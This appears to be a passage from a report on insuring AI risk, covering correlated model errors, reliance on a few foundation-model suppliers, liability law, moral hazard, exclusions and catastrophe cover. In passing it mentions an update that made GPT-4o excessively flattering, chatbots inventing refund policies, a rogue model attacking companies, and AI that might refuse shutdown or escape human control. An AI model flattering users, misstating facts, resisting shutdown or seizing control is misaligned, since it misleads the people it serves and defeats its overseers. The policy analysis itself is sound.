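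s × √((1 + (N − 1)r)/N)

With 100 independent policies, r is 0 and the result is 0.10s. With a correlation of only 0.2, the result is 0.46s, and selling more policies barely lowers it because it cannot fall below s × √r, or about 0.45s.

Suppose each of 100 policies has a 4% chance of costing the insurer €250,000. The insurer expects to pay €1 million in total, whether or not the policies are correlated. The standard deviation of the total is about €490,000 if the policies are independent and about €2.2 million if the correlation between them is 0.2. The insurer would need much more capital to offer the correlated policies safely.

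In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) looked for such correlations in practice. Two of the three work at Munich Re and the third at its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler. They trained several kinds of model on the same California house-price data and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated, with some correlations above 0.7, which they considered strong. They also trained eight versions of one algorithm, leaving a different input out of each. The versions that lacked an unimportant input made especially similar errors because they all relied on location and income.

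In their last experiment, they adapted each foundation model to several tasks and compared the error rates. A model that did well on one task tended to do well on others, particularly similar ones. The pattern was weaker for sorting news by topic than for judging the mood of financial news or tweets.

None of these figures can be used directly as r in the formula. The housing models all valued the same homes, whereas insured models usually serve different customers, which should lower the correlation. The risk for an insurer is that two products built on the same foundation model will go wrong in the same month, but the last experiment shows only that some foundation models are better than others across several tasks.

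### Many products on a few foundation models

Failures could also occur together because many products rely on models from the same few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for foundation models. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. A flaw in one supplier's model could quickly reach every product built on it. The report's example is a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI reversed a week later. Withdrawing a popular model could also change the risk for many businesses at once.

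Trout and colleagues argue that the danger may be smaller than the market share suggests, because each supplier offers several families of models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup from another supplier. But a backup has its own error rate, so if Munich Re has tested a product only with its usual foundation model, the estimate may be wrong as soon as the seller switches. The notes to Bärnreuther's interview on Data Science Conversations list shared foundation models among the main difficulties in this market, along with concept drift and scarce historical data.

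Leung and colleagues argue that aiSure's limits, volume-based premiums and regular reports help to contain the exposure. Limits are the most dependable, because they hold whatever the cause of the failure, but they cap the size of each claim, not the number of claims. If Munich Re backed 50 sellers that had each guaranteed €100,000 to each of 20 customers, and all 50 used the same foundation model, one bad update could cost Munich Re €100 million. It could pay that, which is less than 2% of its 2025 profit, but the danger would grow as it sold more of this cover.

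Volume-based premiums keep income in line with expected claims. If customers use a product twice as much, the insurer expects twice the losses and collects twice the premium. But when losses are strongly correlated, a bad year also becomes almost twice as expensive, so the insurer gets little of the diversification that more business normally brings. Leung and colleagues argue that no plausible buyer would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss.

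Regular reports work best for problems that develop slowly. If ten clients' error rates rise gradually over several months, Munich Re can investigate, raise prices or stop selling new policies. But a sudden fault may cause losses before anyone files a report. The GPT-4o update lasted about a week, so a seller reporting monthly might have reported it only after it ended. Clauses that let Munich Re pause cover after a model update can protect it only from losses that occur after the pause.

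Trout and colleagues describe exclusions and low limits as "blunt (but effective)" tools, and recommend that insurers exclude failures by foundation model suppliers for now. Insurers could be more precise by capping the total amount they insure on any one foundation model, much as a property insurer limits how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast. To do this, Munich Re would need to know which model each client uses and when the client changes it. Munich Re has not said publicly whether it sets such a cap. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same suppliers.

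## Whether insurance and liability can help govern AI risk

Some researchers and insurers hope that insurance can help prevent harm from AI as well as pay for it. An insurer that must pay when an AI system fails has a reason to make its client prevent the failure. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Law or contract makes AI firms pay for the harm they cause.
2. Insurers can measure the risk of that harm.
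3. Premiums and policy conditions then reward safer systems.
4. Insurers monitor their clients and spread good standards.
5. Enough firms buy cover.

Munich Re makes a modest version of the argument, suggesting that its risk assessments can help produce industry standards. Trout and colleagues go further. They think insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, and make AI agents safer in the process, if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. The lead author, Cristian Trout, was already making the case before he joined AIUC, which would profit from such a market. The argument's most prominent critics are Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy.

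### Making AI firms pay

With aiSure, a contract determines who pays. Fraugster promised to reimburse online sellers for missed fraud because the promise helped it win customers. A developer wins no sales by making such a promise to people who aren't its customers, so if its AI system harms them, they have to rely on the law for compensation.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software makers in the United States disclaim liability in terms that users must accept. People who haven't accepted those terms can sue, but they usually have to prove negligence. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024.

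California's bill SB 1047 would have made some developers liable for harm caused by their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

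The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of negligence. But it compensates only individuals, mainly for injury and damaged property, so a bank that loses money on bad valuations still needs a contract to be compensated.

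Even under a clear liability rule, a firm that cannot pay for a catastrophe has too little incentive to prevent one. Suppose a developer has assets of €10 billion and runs a 1% risk each year of causing €100 billion of harm. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is €100 million. A safety measure that costs €200 million and halves the risk would prevent €500 million of expected harm but save the developer only €50 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't pay for it.

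The law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates this point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* with an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to prevent further harm. Weil proposes punitive damages, which exceed the harm actually done, in cases where the company can still afford to pay. If an accident did €5 million of harm but showed that the developer had run a one-in-a-thousand risk of a €100 billion disaster, a court could add €100 million in punitive damages for that risk.

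Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, prefers compulsory insurance. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and could sue only the developer. The law would cap the developer's total liability well above what it could pay by itself, and require it to insure up to that cap. In the example above, insurance for the full €100 billion would cost at least €1 billion a year. Halving the risk would take at least €500 million off a fair premium, so the developer would now spend the €200 million to do so.

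In an abstract posted on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability makes people pay twice. Many victims already have health insurance, and businesses raise their prices to cover the cost of liability insurance. If the extra cost exceeds the gain in safety, the public is worse off. The objection is stronger against strict liability for all AI accidents than against Trout's proposal, which covers only catastrophes.

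Insurance can't replace liability, however, because a company that isn't liable for harm to third parties has no such liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticize the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

### Frequent errors and rare disasters

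Trout's developer will pay for the safety measure only if its insurer can tell that the risk has halved. aiSure is good evidence that insurers can measure some AI risks. A fraud detector makes thousands of similar decisions, and the bank eventually learns which were wrong, so Munich Re can estimate the failure rate from past errors.

Estimating failure rates from tests doesn't work for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, an insurer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which the disaster might happen, and nobody may have thought of those conditions.

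Some harms leave no record. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malicious code. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Car crashes are much easier for insurers to study because they are frequent and hard to hide. In an earlier article, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can model narrow uses of AI that have existed for some time, and mention performance guarantees as an example. They add that these guarantees don't address the safety risks that advocates of liability insurance have in mind.

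Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without a loss record, and that AI is cheaper to test than a nuclear plant because testers can attack a live model to find its weaknesses. Trout's best historical evidence is that nuclear insurers in the 1970s were roughly right about the risk of a serious incident. They estimated one incident per 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, that is one incident about every four years or one every 200.

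That is impressive, but a reactor changes little over decades. Trout and colleagues themselves report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that pace, the best agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy, so an insurer could learn little about the new uses from tests run at the start of the year.

Failure rates can also mislead when the stakes rise. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025 recorded incidents roughly doubled each year, while use of the most advanced AI grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over those years, though they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from chatbots inventing refund policies to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that tracked only the error rate would see steady improvement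 but could still face larger claims.

### Moral hazard and the record of cyber insurance

Insurance can also make clients less careful. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models this moral hazard for a company that sells medical diagnosis software. The insurer can see the company's losses but not how much effort the company puts into the software, for example by collecting more training data.

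Suppose the company can spend €10,000 on better data and cut its expected losses from €50,000 to €30,000. Without insurance, it gains a net €10,000. If an insurer bears 80% of the losses for a fixed premium, the company saves only €4,000 and has no reason to spend the money. If the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium by €16,000, the company has the same incentive as it would without insurance.

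Munich Re can reward improvements made before a policy starts, because it examines the model and bases the premium partly on the results. Deductibles and regular reports give the client some reason to stay careful afterwards. Munich Re has published no evidence that insured models became more accurate than they would otherwise have been. Comparing them with uninsured models would be difficult because sellers with good models are more likely to apply.

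Scholars have argued for years about whether other kinds of insurance help govern risk. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers act much like regulators, because they study how harm happens and decide which precautions are worthwhile. They can refuse cover, set conditions and charge careless clients more. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often fail to act as regulators. Monitoring is expensive, a competitor can copy the safety advice an insurer has paid for, and an insurer competing for customers may charge too little or ask for precautions that exist only on paper.

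Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall when the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. This is more likely when firms were already too careless, for instance because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. It is less likely for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's buyers, because those buyers can take their business elsewhere.

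aiSure mostly covers accidents of that second sort. A bank whose fraud detector keeps missing fraud can replace it, with or without insurance. On Trout's account, aiSure therefore operates where insurance adds least to safety. Success there wouldn't show that insurers can control catastrophic risks, and failure wouldn't show that they can't.

Cyber insurance is a better test, since its early supporters made similar promises. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would identify the best security measures and give discounts to firms that adopted them. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers instead set premiums by a client's revenue and industry. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020,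 insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

Some insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied afterward sometimes kept investigators from recording or sharing their findings, because victims could use those findings in court.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously and require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout also argues that crude pricing does some good, because a premium that rises with a company's AI use discourages excessive use, even if it doesn't reward careful use.

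The reply is only partly convincing. A higher premium for every user may slow safe activities as much as dangerous ones. Munich Re studies each model, which avoids the worst fault of early cyber insurance, but it does this for a small number of clients. A rival could offer a short questionnaire and a quick decision instead. Schwarcz and Wolff found that pressure from brokers and clients kept many cyber insurers from using more thorough assessments.

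### Standards and shared data

Insurers have spread safety standards before. US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment, and its certification mark later became a common condition for insurance. Trout and colleagues also cite a project in which American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop safer procedures. Doctors who adopted the procedures paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though it's hard to separate the project's effect from that of other medical advances.

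AIUC is trying something similar. It maintains AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it updates every quarter, and sells insurance alongside audits. To earn a certificate, a company must adopt specific safeguards and pass third-party tests. The safeguards against hallucinations include filters that check whether a source supports an answer. ISO 42001, an older international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC's approach is more demanding, but AIUC also earns money when more companies need certificates and insurance.

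aiSure takes a narrower approach, because Munich Re agrees on a measured result with each client. That avoids rewarding a safeguard that looks good on paper and does nothing. It also teaches other companies very little. Munich Re has published papers on its statistical methods, but not the thresholds it accepts, its clients' test results or the causes of their claims. A competing insurer can't learn from a failure it never hears about.

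Competing firms tend to share too little data and fund too little safety research. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to keep their data private by default, and urge reinsurers and industry bodies to organize sharing. Weil, who wants liability to be central to AI governance, concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone won't lead companies to fund enough safety research, because much of the benefit goes to others.

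Sources also disagree about who should check AI systems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* answers that Underwriters Laboratories could rely on demand from buyers because a faulty appliance usually hurts the person who bought it, whereas a rogue AI model might attack a company that has never dealt with its developer. AI Frontiers prefers the example of car insurance, where insurers pay for crash research and benefit from fewer crashes themselves.

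The same difference limits what aiSure can show about standards. Barkr's customers want accurate valuations, so they will ask for a standard that measures accuracy, but they have much less reason to demand protection for strangers.

### Exclusions and rival policies

Most insurance for AI harm is still unintentional. Trout and colleagues cite a March 2026 estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to risks from AI agents was "silent AI", meaning losses that may fall under older policies that neither name nor exclude AI. This cover does little to make anyone careful, because the insurer has neither priced the risk nor asked about it.

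US insurers have begun to remove AI coverage from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions from January 2026 that let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusions define generative AI to include any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such exclusion forms by the spring of 2026.

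Leung and colleagues observe that these exclusions can apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI. Such losses could include many ordinary accidents. If a builder uses a chatbot to plan a scaffold and the scaffold falls, the insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even though people put it up. Courts will have to decide how large a part AI must play in a loss for the exclusion to apply.

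Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the exclusions to create "repurchase demand" from companies that want their cover back. Several specialists hope to meet that demand. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy backed by Lloyd's of London, and it emphasizes hallucinations and wider AI liability. AIUC followed in July with cover for AI agents. Coalition focuses on deepfakes, and Apollo ibott on autonomous systems. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million and expect performance guarantees like aiSure to become a smaller part of the market.

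Companies could also respond to an exclusion by going without cover. aiSure's named clients buy it partly because a guarantee helps them sell, a reason many AI users don't have. The companies that could cause the largest losses may be unable to buy enough cover even if they want it. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy as much insurance as they need even for lawsuits over much smaller harms, and expects large developers to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which have little power to make their parent companies slow down.

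### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could struggle to cover an AI catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars. Above about $50 billion, they expect almost no private cover and propose combining several other sources of money.

One option is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The leading AI developers would insure each other and so have a reason to inspect each other's work. But only a handful of firms would share any loss, so a disaster at one could damage the finances of them all.

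Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside investors, who would put up money in advance, receive high interest, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurred. But these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance coverage, and investors in an AI bond would know far less about the danger than the developers do.

The government could then cover losses above a fixed amount. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their coverage, which held up construction projects and flights until the US government stepped in. Agreeing on a government backstop beforehand could prevent a similar loss of coverage, and would let the government demand safety measures in return. A cheap or free backstop would create moral hazard of its own, because developers would keep the profits from taking risks while taxpayers covered part of the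 losses.

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring AI risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry owes for an accident. Insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop. Europe's Paris Convention has a larger first layer but a much smaller total, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026): at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states jointly. If an AI disaster cost $100 billion, private layers the size of the American ones would cover less than 14%.

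Trout credits nuclear insurers with regular inspections and safety advice. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and once helped oust a chief executive who had ignored its warnings. But the industry founded that institute only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the Price-Anderson Act was already 22 years old. Public regulators also inspected plants throughout, so nobody can credit the later improvement to insurance alone.

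AI differs from nuclear power in ways that matter to an insurer. A reactor stays in one place under one operator, and a radiation release is fairly easy to identify. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it, and thousands of companies may adapt it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. If criminals used a modified model to shut down a power grid, the parties could argue over whether the developer, the person who modified the model or the criminals had caused the loss.

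aiSure provides no evidence about losses like these. Its policies depend on promises to customers, such as catching 99% of frauds, and a model can keep such a promise while helping someone attack a hospital. Nor does a low error rate show that an AI system would accept being shut down. In the worst cases that some experts fear, people lose control of AI permanently, and Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction. They suggest covering smaller disasters that would become more likely for the same reasons. To price that cover, an insurer would have to judge how often a small loss of control leads to a large one, and it has no past cases to count.
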